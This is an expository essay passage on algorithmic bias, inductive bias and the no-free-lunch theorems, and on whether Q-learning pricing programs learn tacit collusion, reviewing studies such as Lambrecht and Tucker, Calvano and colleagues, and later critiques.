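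This problem differs from the one in the worked example. The models learn from defaults, so they don't copy loan officers' decisions, and their predictions are more accurate than the old ones. But past discrimination may still have affected who has savings and a steady income, and therefore who defaults. Johnson points out more generally that even a carefully collected random sample will reflect injustice if injustice has shaped the world it describes. Cleaning such data won't help, because they contain no mistakes.

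A price gap can also exist where a test finds no use of proxies. In Huang and Hooker's 2026 study, just over half of the Illinois car insurers that failed the premium comparison passed the corrected test for racial proxies.

### The job advert that fewer women saw

A program can also produce unequal results without any prejudice in its data. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). They ran the same plain advert on Facebook in 191 countries, targeting both men and women aged 18 or over. Facebook displayed it about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was largest among people aged 35 to 44, with men seeing the advert 45 percent more often than women.

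Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167 percent of the time compared with 0.131 percent, which counts against the explanation that the program had learned that women are less interested. Women were also no harder to find on Facebook, where they made up 54 percent of American users and were more active than men.

The program might also have learned the prejudices of each country. Lambrecht and Tucker therefore checked whether the gap was smaller in countries where more women work or go to school, or where institutions do more to ensure equal treatment, and found no significant relationship. This check is weaker than the one on clicks because the World Bank's index of equal treatment covered only 42 of the countries, and the researchers counted those without data as not above the median.

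Lambrecht and Tucker's own explanation is that advertisers pay more to reach women. Each time someone opens a page, advertisers bid in an automatic auction for the space on it. The STEM advert's maximum bid was 20 cents a click in most countries, for both men and women. Suppose a clothing retailer bids 30 cents to reach young women and does not bid for men. The retailer will usually win the auctions for those women, and the STEM advert will go to men. Facebook's suggested bids, which Lambrecht and Tucker collected separately, were on average higher for women, particularly in the age group where the advert had reached women least. Advertisers may pay this premium because women who click on an advert are more likely than men to buy something, as they were in data from an online retailer.

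The website paid almost exactly the same for a click from a man as for one from a woman, about 12 cents. This is consistent with the explanation, because the website had set the same limit for both. It lost the expensive auctions for women, and an advertiser pays nothing for an auction it loses.

In Friedman and Nissenbaum's terms this looks like emergent bias, because the inequality came from using a cost-saving program in a market where other advertisers valued women's attention more than men's. The researchers found the same pattern on three other advertising platforms. They tried to correct it with a separate campaign for women, but Facebook rejected the campaign because American law does not allow employment adverts aimed at only one sex.

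Their result also shows a limit to the economist Gary Becker's argument that competition should reduce discrimination. Becker reasoned that an employer who refuses good workers from some group leaves them to rivals, who can hire them cheaply. But this advert cost more to show to women than to men, so an advertiser trying to save money had no reason to correct the imbalance.

### Whether a program's bias is easier to correct

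Defenders of algorithms reply that bias in a program is at least easier to find and remove than bias in a person. Cowgill and Tucker make this argument; Tucker also co-wrote the advert study. Like Sunstein, they consider programs easier to test than people, and they add that a firm has reason to correct a program that underrates good applicants or reliable borrowers, since those mistakes cost it money. Anyone who tests a program thoroughly will almost always find some unfairness, so a scandal about an algorithm doesn't show that the people it replaced were fairer.

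This is a strong reply to anyone who would return to human decisions solely because of the biased-data argument. In the worked example, the lender could find out in an afternoon that the program favors North by changing the district on each application and checking how the score changes.

Correcting bias is harder than detecting it, however, partly because people must first agree on what fairness requires. Johnson recounts a 2016 proof by Kleinberg and others that several reasonable standards of fairness conflict whenever groups differ in their underlying rates and predictions are imperfect. For example, a lender's program might sort people into high risk, of whom 60 percent default, and low risk, of whom 10 percent do. These rates are the same for renters and homeowners, so the labels mean the same thing for both. The program rates 50 of 100 renters as high risk, but only 20 of 100 homeowners.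 Of the 65 renters who would repay, it wrongly marks 20 as high risk, or 31 percent. Of the 80 homeowners who would repay, it wrongly marks 8, or 10 percent. The lender could equalise those error rates, but then the labels would no longer mean the same thing for both groups. The proof applies to human judgment as well, so it gives no reason to prefer loan officers, but it does mean that measuring a program's bias isn't enough to decide what to change.

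Some corrections also only appear to work. OECS describes research in which methods for removing bias from word embeddings mostly hid it. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could gradually develop limits on how strongly a variable may stand in for a protected trait. Such limits would often reduce accuracy, because a variable that tracks race may also help predict repayment.

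Lambrecht and Tucker expect that publishing the code would not have exposed the problem with the STEM advert either, because an inspector would have found a program designed to keep advertising costs down, with no sign of how this would affect women. Cowgill and Tucker conclude that regulators should examine outcomes instead of prescribing how firms build their programs. They also warn that firms may respond to scrutiny by returning to human discretion, where bias is harder to detect.

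### Unequal prices and high prices

The studies of lending and insurance compare what different groups pay, while the argument about collusion concerns how much buyers pay in general. If a seller charges half of its customers 8 dollars and the other half 12 for the same thing, a fairness test will show a gap of 4 dollars. The seller could pass the test by charging everyone 12, which would leave no customer better off. In Lee's simulated market, sellers who charge the monopoly price charge it to every buyer, so they could collude perfectly without discriminatory bias. Evidence that algorithms treat groups unequally is therefore not evidence about whether they keep prices above the competitive level.

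Remedies for discrimination and collusion can conflict. Cowgill and Tucker note that transparency makes collusion easier in many settings. If sellers had to publish their pricing programs so that outsiders could check them for discrimination, each seller could also study how its rivals would respond to a price cut.

How bias gets into a program matters for the claim that pricing programs lack human failings, but more for some programs than for others. A program trained to imitate past human prices could pick up cognitive biases as easily as prejudice. If a program learned to predict the asking prices of the loss-averse condominium owners in Boston from data that included what each had paid, it would learn to set a higher price when an owner faced a loss, making it loss-averse in effect. Language models learn from human writing, so they might also carry such biases into prices.

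A pricing program that learns only from the results of prices it tries has no human decisions to copy. People still choose its objective, including how much weight it gives to future profit, and that choice can affect how it competes.

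## The view that no learner is without bias

Even a pricing program that has no human decisions to copy needs inductive bias, because past sales alone are not enough to predict what will happen at a price the seller has never charged. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made the general argument in 1980, and it applies to people as much as to programs.

### Why a learner needs a preference

Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, argues that a learner without inductive bias would have to keep every rule that fits the examples. Some of those rules would include a new case in the category and others would exclude it, so the learner could classify only the examples it had already seen.

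Counting confirms this. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, imagine someone who wants to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. There are $2^3 = 8$ kinds of bowl, and $2^8 = 256$ ways to label them all as tasty or not. Each kind of bowl that the learner tries halves the number of labellings that still fit. Suppose it has tried six kinds and all were bad. Four labellings remain:

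| Remaining labelling | Hot, bright, no smell | Hot, bright, smelly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | bad | bad |
| 2 | bad | tasty |
| 3 | tasty | bad |
| 4 | tasty | tasty |

For each of the two untried bowls, half of the remaining labellings predict "tasty", so the six bad bowls give the learner no information about the other two. A larger sample doesn't change this. With 20 yes/no features there are 1,048,576 kinds of case, and after the learner has seen a million of them, the remaining labellings still split evenly on each of the other 48,576.

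If the learner is restricted to rules that use at most one feature, such as "hot bowls are tasty" or "no bowl is tasty", it has eight rules to choose from. Only "no bowl is tasty" fits the six examples, so the learner predicts that the last two bowls will be bad as well. It can generalise now, but only because of an assumption that may be false. If the tasty bowls are the ones that are both hot and bright, none of the eight rules can express that. Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, explain that a concept may be impossible to describe, and therefore to learn, in an unsuitable language. They propose programs that extend their own language when it fails, but such a program still needs some basis for preferring one extension to another.

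### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, turned this kind of counting into a theorem. In its simplest version there are finitely many possible cases, each with one of two labels, and a target $f$ is a complete assignment of labels to cases. A learning algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ that omits at least one case, and returns a prediction for every case. Let $L_{\text{unseen}}$ be the share of the omitted cases that it gets wrong. If all possible targets have equal weight, then for every algorithm

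$$\mathbf{E}_{f \sim \text{uniform}}\left[L_{\text{unseen}}(A(S))\right] = \frac{1}{2}$$

The oatmeal example shows why. Whatever the learner predicts for the last two bowls, one of the four possible labellings makes both predictions right, two make exactly one right, and one makes both wrong. On average, the learner does as well as it would by flipping a coin. Wolpert's own version also allows for noise, so that bowls with the same features can differ in taste, and it averages over all possible relationships between features and taste.

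The result depends on how one measures error. It holds when every wrong answer counts as 1 and every right answer as 0. According to the abstract of a 1995 working paper by Wolpert, algorithms do differ under other measures, such as squared error. Suppose an unseen value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A guess of 1 has an average squared error of 0.5, while a guess of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25. This exception matters for pricing programs, which usually predict sales quantities. But learning from the data still doesn't help, because the best method under the uniform average is to ignore the data and always guess the middle.

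The theorem applies even to cross-validation, which data scientists often use to choose among methods. They hold back part of the data, fit each method to the rest, and keep the method that best predicts the part they held back. Wolpert's *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) compares a scientist who does this with one who keeps the method with the worst score. Averaged over all possible targets, the two scientists do equally well. Few people would choose the worst-scoring method in practice, and Wolpert doesn't recommend it. He concludes that trust in cross-validation rests on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

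Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the equal weights. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the past carries no information about the future, so it is hardly surprising that all methods fail equally. Wolpert replies that he uses the uniform average as a tool and does not believe the world is like that. An algorithm does well to the extent that it is aligned with the problems it is used on. Observing that real problems are not uniformly random is therefore not enough to justify any particular algorithm, since they could depart from uniformity in a way that favours a different one.

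Sterkenburg and Grünwald think that Wolpert should justify his average before asking others to justify theirs. But they still accept a weaker claim that needs no average. For any algorithm that maps data alone to conclusions, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough to support Mitchell, so the argument about bias doesn't depend on the dispute over equal weights.

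They add that many standard methods need more than data. Least squares, for example, also needs a family of curves to choose from. Given a family, a mathematician can show that it is more sensible to minimise the error than to maximise it. That justifies the method in general, but the choice of family has to be justified separately for each problem.

### A preference for simplicity

Some assumptions may suit many problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the structure in data by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but at most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string. Nearly all the targets in Wolpert's average are therefore patternless, whereas Goldblum and colleagues find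 that the labels in real datasets compress well.

They also find that neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI, favour simple patterns even far outside the field engineers designed them for. They arranged tables of data, about subjects such as clicks on adverts and airline delays, as images with one pixel for each column, and trained a small image-recognition network on them. It predicted well, although the position of a pixel meant nothing. In another experiment, the language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that took longer formulas to generate, and its larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly. Even untrained GPT-2 networks, with random settings, tended to produce simple sequences, so their preference could not have come from human writing.

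Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in deciding how to build models. That is a reasonable reply to engineers who cite the theorems to argue that every task needs its own specialised design. It does not refute Mitchell's argument, because a preference for simplicity is itself an inductive bias. Wolpert makes the same point about earlier attempts to escape his theorem through Kolmogorov complexity. In his view, these attempts assume from the start that short descriptions are more likely to be true.

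A preference can be a strict limit, like the ban on rules with two features, or a matter of degree. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, calls the second kind a soft inductive bias and illustrates it with a polynomial, a curve built from powers of $x$. The program may use high powers, but it minimises

$$\text{misfit to the data} + \sum_j \gamma^{\,j} w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

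where $w_j$ is the coefficient on $x^j$. The penalty grows with the power, so the program draws a straight line through points that lie on one and bends the curve only when the data require it.

Wilson argues that larger networks often have stronger preferences among patterns than smaller ones, even though they can represent more patterns. After training, larger networks tend to compress to a smaller size than networks with fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. The reason is still an open question, but Wilson suggests that as parameters are added, the settings that fit the data in a simple way take up a growing share of all possible settings, so training becomes more likely to reach one of them. Researchers have obtained competitive results by drawing settings at random until some of them fit the data.

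A standard bound shows how much work such a preference does. Before seeing any data, give each possible rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to 1. If errors lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(h) \leq \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $\hat{R}(h)$ is the rule's error on $n$ examples and $R(h)$ its expected error on new ones. With 10,000 examples and 99 percent confidence, a rule with weight $2^{-100}$ can do at most 6 percentage points worse on new cases than on old ones. For a rule with weight $2^{-10{,}000}$ the figure is 59 points, which is hardly a guarantee. The bound does not say that any highly weighted rule will fit the examples in the first place, and in a patternless world none would.

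It also assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. Sterkenburg points out in *Values in Machine Learning* that this is implausible for some real problems. Pricing is probably one of them, because rivals may change their prices in response to a seller's new price.

### Two demand curves from the same sales

Suppose a seller whose product costs 1 per unit has tried two prices. It sold 6 units at a price of 4, and 4 units at a price of 6. A straight line, $q = 10 - p$, fits both results exactly. So does the curve $q = 24/p$, which has constant elasticity: a given percentage change in price always has the same proportional effect on sales. The profits they predict are

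$$(p-1)(10-p) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (p-1)\frac{24}{p} = 24 - \frac{24}{p}$$

| Price | Sales (line) | Profit (line) | Sales (curve) | Profit (curve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 5.5 | 4.5 | 20.25 | 4.36 | 19.64 |
| 6 | 4 | 20 | 4 | 20 |
| 9 | 1 | 8 | 2.67 | 21.33 |
| 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 23 |

The best price is 5.5 with the line, but there is no best price with the curve, because every increase brings a little more profit, which approaches 24 but never reaches it. A program that used the curve would keep raising its price until it hit whatever cap its programmer had set. Both cases use the same sales data, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed shape of demand.

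Constant-elasticity curves don't always lead to higher prices. If the seller had sold 3 units instead of 4 at the price of 6, the order would be reversed, with a best price of 4.50 on the line and about 2.41 on the constant-elasticity curve. So we can't tell from the fact that every program has inductive bias whether programs will overcharge or undercharge. But that fact does cast doubt on Ezrachi and Stucke's unstated premise that programs' failings lower prices less often than human failings do.

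The seller could test the two shapes by charging 9, where the line predicts 1 sale and the curve predicts 2.67. But a program that relies on the line is unlikely to try 9, since the line predicts a profit of only 8 there, so the assumption makes the program less likely to collect the evidence that could correct it. If the seller did try 9 and sold 2.5 units, a program restricted to straight lines could not fit all the results. A program that merely preferred straight lines could fit a curve instead, though many different curves would pass through the three points.

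### Where the assumptions enter

The shape of the demand curve is only one source of inductive bias. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) attributes it to both the functions a network can represent and the algorithm that trains it. In a pricing program, it can also come from the features, the starting values and the training data.

Features are the facts the program may use. A program with no record of the day of the week has to treat a busy Saturday and a slow Tuesday as the same situation, and may attribute extra sales to the price when they were due to the weekend. The programs Baek and colleagues analyse leave out rivals' prices, an omission that has worse effects.

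Starting values matter most for programs that learn by trial and error. Suppose a program begins with a profit estimate of zero for every price and always charges the price with the highest estimate. The first price that earns a profit will have a higher estimate than all the untried ones, and the program may never try another. If the estimates start very high instead, trying a price lowers its estimate, so the program moves on to the next.

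The learning rule determines how the program revises its estimates. A rule that gives most of the weight to last week's sales assumes that the market changes quickly, while one that averages over two years assumes that it is stable. The rule can also affect how high prices end up when several programs learn at once.

Training data are a less clear case. A seller's own sales records are evidence, not inductive bias. But someone decides which records to use, and if they contain only prices of 4 and 6, the program's other assumptions determine what it does at a price of 9. Data from elsewhere can also act as assumptions. A program trained in a simulated market, or on another shop's sales, enters a new market with assumptions that nothing there has yet confirmed. Language models likewise start with assumptions learned from human writing.

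### Whether a designer's choice is a human bias

People make most of these choices, so one could argue that inductive bias is human bias. The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued along these lines in 2024, and Sterkenburg sets out and criticises her argument. Data never determine a general conclusion, so designers must add assumptions. They need reasons for those assumptions, and Johnson argues that the reasons eventually depend on social and political values. One of her examples is a sleeping drug approved after trials that ignored differences between male and female metabolism. Treating the male body as standard was simpler, and women took doses that were too high.

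Sterkenburg thinks this conclusion is hasty. A designer may assume that demand is roughly a straight line because the evidence suggests it is, and that reason concerns truth. But he agrees that designers also have other reasons, many of them practical. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues built a network to read handwritten digits. Their training method needed a measure of error that changed smoothly, so they minimised squared error rather than the number of mistakes. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) likewise argues that cognitive values, such as the sparing use of resources, deeply shape how people build learning systems.

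So designers' values do enter programs, but this doesn't mean that programs reason like their designers. The line in the pricing example gives a best price of $(10 + c)/2$, where $c$ is the current cost of a unit. The formula doesn't include what the seller once paid for its stock or machines, so when $c = 1$ the program will charge 5.5 whether or not that means a loss on an old purchase. The condominium owners in Boston, by contrast, asked for more when they faced such a loss. The program is not loss-averse, even though a person chose the straight line it uses, perhaps only for convenience.

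The program's goal is another human choice, and it is easy to confuse with inductive bias. Sterkenburg suggests treating the measure of success as part of the problem the program has to solve, although he concedes the two are hard to separate in practice. Two programs with the same goal and the same data can still set different prices, as the line and the curve show.

Some philosophers use "bias" more broadly, for any assumption used to draw a conclusion that the evidence alone doesn't settle. In this neutral sense, Johnson writes, "bias exists anywhere induction does". For example, many different three-dimensional scenes could produce the same two-dimensional pattern of light in the eye, and the human visual system settles on one partly by assuming that light comes from above. A robot navigating an obstacle course would need a similar assumption. Antony (2022) argues in *The Importance of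 Being Partial* that such biases make human knowledge possible.

In this sense of the word, nobody can claim that algorithms are free of bias, and people and programs may well share some biases because they deal with the same world. But Ezrachi and Stucke meant cognitive biases such as loss aversion, and Mitchell's argument does not show that a program must have those.

### Human rules of thumb as useful bias

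Designers could also give programs human biases on purpose. Fabi and Hagendorff recommend this for uncertain and fast-changing environments, on the ground that human rules of thumb, or heuristics, are often good inductive biases. Their argument relies on a standard result about prediction error:

$$\text{expected squared error} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Variance is how much a method's predictions would change if it had learned from a different sample. Statisticians also use "bias" to mean a method's average error. The forum post *Inductive Bias* defines statistical bias as a systematic direction in errors, and inductive bias as a systematic direction in how a learner revises its beliefs.

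Suppose a flexible method predicts weekly sales correctly on average, but with a variance of 9, while a rule of thumb is off by 2 on average and has a variance of 1. Leaving out the noise, which is the same for both, the expected squared error is 9 for the flexible method and $2^2 + 1 = 5$ for the rule of thumb, so the rule of thumb predicts better. With nine times as much data, the variances would typically fall to 1 and 0.11, and the flexible method would predict better, with an error of 1 compared with 4.11.

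Investors use a rule of this kind when they divide their money equally among $N$ investments. The alternative, mean-variance optimisation, calculates the best mix from estimates of the investments' returns and risks. In *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* (2015), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that the equal split can earn more under some conditions. He also objects to linking heuristics with the fast, error-prone System 1 and calculation with the reliable System 2, since investors can choose the equal split deliberately. This weakens part of Ezrachi and Stucke's argument, because a program that avoids mental shortcuts will not necessarily pursue profit more successfully than a manager who uses them.

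In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love (2018) study two well-known rules. Tallying counts the points for and against an option without weighing them, and take-the-best decides on the most reliable cue that separates the options. They prove that both rules are equivalent to Bayesian inference, the standard method of updating beliefs on evidence, with infinitely strong initial beliefs. Ordinary regression is at the opposite extreme because it relies on the data alone. Models between these extremes performed better, so the success of heuristics doesn't show that it is good to ignore information. A designer who wants to benefit from a human heuristic should therefore probably build it in as a soft preference that data can override, much as Wilson recommends for networks.

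People don't always follow the best version of a simple rule. *Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (Eissa, Gold and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual trade-off assumes strategies that are optimal for their level of complexity, and that worse strategies can reverse it. A bias can also be worse than none. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) notes that among the generalisations that fit a learner's examples, at least one gets every new case wrong. The learner restricted to one-feature rules gets both of the untried bowls of oatmeal wrong if both are tasty.

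Fabi and Hagendorff call their own proposals tentative, and expect little benefit for programs with ample computing power and a stable, well-defined task. A shop with thousands of products and few sales of each is a more promising case. Its program might assume, as a human manager might, that buyers of every product in a category are equally sensitive to price. With so little data, this could well work better than a separate estimate for each product. The program would also tend to overprice products whose buyers are more sensitive than average and underprice the others.

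## Whether self-learning pricing programs follow a strategy

When several self-learning pricing programs reach high prices together, they may have found a competent strategy, as Ezrachi and Stucke feared, or they may share an error that happens to raise profits. Most of the evidence for the first explanation comes from Q-learning simulations.

In *Algorithmic Pricing Agents and Tacit Collusion* (2017), Ittoo and Petit argued that technical obstacles make tacit collusion among Q-learning programs less likely than lawyers had assumed. The obstacles they describe follow from the way Q-learning works.

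### How Q-learning works

A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. In most pricing experiments, the situation is the pair of prices that two sellers charged in the previous round. Each cell holds an estimate of what a price is worth in that situation, counting both immediate profit and discounted later profit. After each round the program revises one cell:

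$$Q(s,p) \;\leftarrow\; (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $p$ the price the program charged, $\pi$ the profit it earned in that round and $s'$ the new situation. The term with $\max$ is the highest estimate in the row for $s'$. As before, $\delta$ is the discount factor. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, determines how far a single round can move the estimate.

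Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, study a market with two sellers and only two prices, the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.93. Each seller earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. A seller that undercuts alone earns 0.368. Suppose both charged the high price last round, and the program's estimates for this situation are 6.00 for staying high and 6.10 for cutting. It cuts and earns 0.368. In the new situation its best estimate is only 4.90, because in earlier rounds the rival usually responded to a cut with a low price of its own. With $\alpha = 0.15$ and $\delta = 0.95$, the estimate for cutting becomes

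$$0.85 \times 6.10 + 0.15 \times (0.368 + 0.95 \times 4.90) \approx 5.94$$

This is below 6.00, so the program will keep its price high the next time it faces this situation. It has learned to avoid the price cut without any instruction about rivals or punishment.

The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by picking a price at random. Researchers typically make exploration fade by having the program pick at random in round $t$ with probability $e^{-\beta t}$, so a larger $\beta$ makes exploration fade faster.

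### The doubts of 2017

A single Q-learning program in a stable environment will eventually find the best policy if it tries every price often enough in every situation. With two programs, this guarantee no longer holds, because each one's best price changes as the other learns. Ittoo and Petit conclude that ordinary Q-learning "breaks down" among competitors. Nash Q-learning, a more elaborate version, explicitly accounts for rivals, but it needs a separate table for each rival and information about rivals' profits, which firms keep private. The tables also grow exponentially with the number of sellers. Firms may disagree about how long a round should last, and a program that explores a lot makes its prices harder for the others to learn from.

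Ittoo and Petit also cite evidence that collusion among learning programs can fail after small changes in costs or prices, although the study they cite tested a simpler rule than Q-learning. They think this fragility may be unsurprising, because the way animals and humans learn was the main inspiration for the principle behind Q-learning. On this view, whatever undermines tacit collusion among people would also undermine it among programs.

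But the origin of a method is weak evidence about its biases. In the formula above, a result 0.1 better than expected moves the estimate as far as one 0.1 worse, so the program has no loss aversion. Like animals and people, though, it has to learn from the actions it has tried. Ittoo and Petit left the question open, and expected that deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, might remove some of the obstacles.

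### What Calvano and colleagues found

Calvano and colleagues tested ordinary Q-learning, which Ittoo and Petit had dismissed. Two sellers with equal costs compete in the same type of market as Lee's, with 15 possible prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each program receives both prices from the previous round, so its table covers 225 situations and has 3,375 cells. It has no information about demand and treats the rival's price like any other input. In the main experiment, it still sets its price at random in two of every three rounds after 100,000 rounds, but in fewer than one in 50 after a million.

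The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and stopped a session once neither program's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds. Nearly all sessions reached this point, although nothing guaranteed that they would. With settings in the middle of the range tested, they took 850,000 rounds on average. The collusion index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across the range, and at 0.85 in the main experiment.

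The result held under many changes to the market. The index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It was still 0.80 when demand varied at random, and 0.71 when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. A competitor that entered and left at random disrupted the result most, pushing the index below 0.60 and making many price cuts profitable.

Two checks suggest that the programs needed threats to keep prices high. Programs without memory, which cannot retaliate, earned only slightly more than the coarse price list alone would explain. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, so that later punishment mattered little, the index dropped to 0.16, of which about 0.12 could come from the price list. The memory result may depend on the learning settings, however. Bichler and colleagues mention later work by Lambin in which Q-learning programs reach high prices without tracking any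 state, which suggests that learning error may explain the high prices.

### The forced price cut

To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Afterwards both programs followed their learned tables again. The rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven rounds. In more than 95 percent of cases, the program that cut its price first earned less overall than it would have without the cut.

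This looks like the reward-and-punishment strategy that Harrington's definition of collusion requires. The rival's response makes the cut unprofitable, and the return to high prices rewards the seller for stopping. When the forced program regained control, it did not go straight back to its old price, which suggests it had learned to anticipate retaliation. After a small forced cut, both programs lowered their prices further before raising them again. Calvano and colleagues argue that a system simply returning to rest would not overshoot like this. Across the settings they tried, harsher retaliation was also correlated with higher profits (0.76).

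Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, found partly similar results in a market where two sellers take turns setting prices, so that each program responds to the rival's current price. With few possible prices, the programs often settled on high prices sustained by reward and punishment. With more possible prices, they increasingly fell into cycles in which they repeatedly undercut each other until one sharply raised its price. Average prices in these cycles were above the competitive level, but the cycles were generally not an equilibrium, so at least one seller could have done better by changing its strategy.

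### Threat or habit

The forced cut shows how programs respond to a lower price, but not whether they respond differently to other changes. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, repeated the test and got the same pattern, then forced one program to raise its price. The rival again lowered its price, although it could have gained customers by doing nothing. When they held one program's price permanently just above the competitive level, the other lowered its price too little and lost most of its customers. Grondin and colleagues suspect that the programs return to their usual prices after any disturbance, which would make the apparent punishment more of a habit than a strategy for deterring price cuts.

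The response to a price rise is suggestive but not conclusive, because a genuine punishment strategy may respond to any departure from the usual prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of programs, switched off learning and followed the prices from each of the 225 situations. In 914 pairs, every situation led back to the same prices or the same cycle, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found this property in 92 percent of their sessions and read it as evidence that the programs systematically restart cooperation. But pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices 70 percent of the time, though they took 14 rounds on average, compared with five for trained pairs.

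The overshooting may also have a simple explanation. Calvano and colleagues report that when both programs had settled on 1.78 and one cut its price by almost any amount, the other responded by charging about 1.54. If the table contains fairly low prices for most unfamiliar situations, the other program will respond to a cut from 1.78 to 1.70 with a price well below 1.70, whether or not that price works as a threat.

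A low price in response to a cut can still deter cuts, whatever produced it. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the one-round cut is unprofitable in 92 percent of their pairs. They then calculated the best possible plan against each rival's learned responses, allowing several price changes, and found that it raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. For example, suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn 0.323 each a round. The rival responds to most cuts with a low price, but happens to stay at 1.78 if the other seller charges 1.66. A seller that discovered this could charge 1.66 permanently and earn 0.352 a round. The programs miss such opportunities because they have almost stopped exploring by the time their prices settle.

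These figures conflict with the original ones. Calvano and colleagues reported that both programs played a best response in about half of their main sessions, and that the average program lost only 0.2 percent by not playing one. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair in which both programs played a best response. They think the earlier calculation considered only one departure from the learned strategy at a time, although Calvano and colleagues describe it as a comparison with the best response. The newer programs also trained differently, learning for a fixed two million rounds with regular restarts. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs under the original stopping rule, the best plan gained 10.4 percent. The sample is small, but the result suggests that retaliation prevents the simplest price cut and leaves more profitable ones unpunished.

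### Whether training takes too long

Bichler and colleagues cite a report that, by 2018, the price of an average product on Amazon changed every ten minutes. At that pace, 850,000 rounds would take about 16 years.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that no obvious adjustment would fix this. With two prices, each seller has only 16 possible strategies, so the researchers could check every combination. Two strategies that punish price cuts can each form an equilibrium if both sellers use the same one. The first charges the high price until either seller cuts, then charges the low price permanently. The second, win-stay-lose-shift, charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price in the last round and the low price otherwise, so it returns to the high price after one round of punishment.

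Neither strategy is an equilibrium while the programs explore heavily, because a rival that often picks prices at random can't reliably reward restraint. With a discount factor of 0.95, win-stay-lose-shift becomes an equilibrium only once the probability of a random choice falls below 29 percent. Even then, both programs have to try the high price together several times in a short period before they learn to prefer it. In the main simulation, where exploration faded at a rate of $\beta = 0.0001$, the probability reached that threshold after about 12,300 rounds, and 41 percent of pairs eventually settled on win-stay-lose-shift. More than half settled on combinations that were not equilibria. When exploration faded a hundred times faster, the probability reached the threshold after 123 rounds, but only about 1 percent of pairs learned either of the punishing strategies.

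The published version, also called *Artificial Collusion*, concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria "only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective". With a discount factor of 0.95, a firm values profit 100 rounds ahead at less than 1 percent of the same profit now, so collusion that begins after hundreds of thousands of rounds is worth practically nothing to the firm.

Calvano and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that profits start to rise long before the programs settle. Firms could also train their programs in a simulated market, where a whole session takes seconds. But a program trained with one partner must then compete with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It recovered to a somewhat lower level than before in less than a tenth of the original training time, but that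 still meant tens of thousands of rounds, which would take months at ten minutes each.

Competing firms would also have to choose similar programs. When Grondin and colleagues had two programs reduce their exploration at different speeds, the one that explored longer profited from the other's fixed behavior, and it became difficult for both to earn high profits. Calvano and colleagues had already identified differences between programs as an open issue.

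### Newer learning methods

Bichler and colleagues find little evidence that firms use Q-learning for pricing, so results from more modern methods matter. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares table-based Q-learning with two of them. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each price with a neural network, so what it learns in one situation also affects its estimates for similar ones. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the pricing policy directly, in small steps. The table-based programs colluded more than those using the newer methods, and PPO was the least prone to high prices. This counts against the idea that high prices require skill, because more capable learners would then be expected to reach them more easily.

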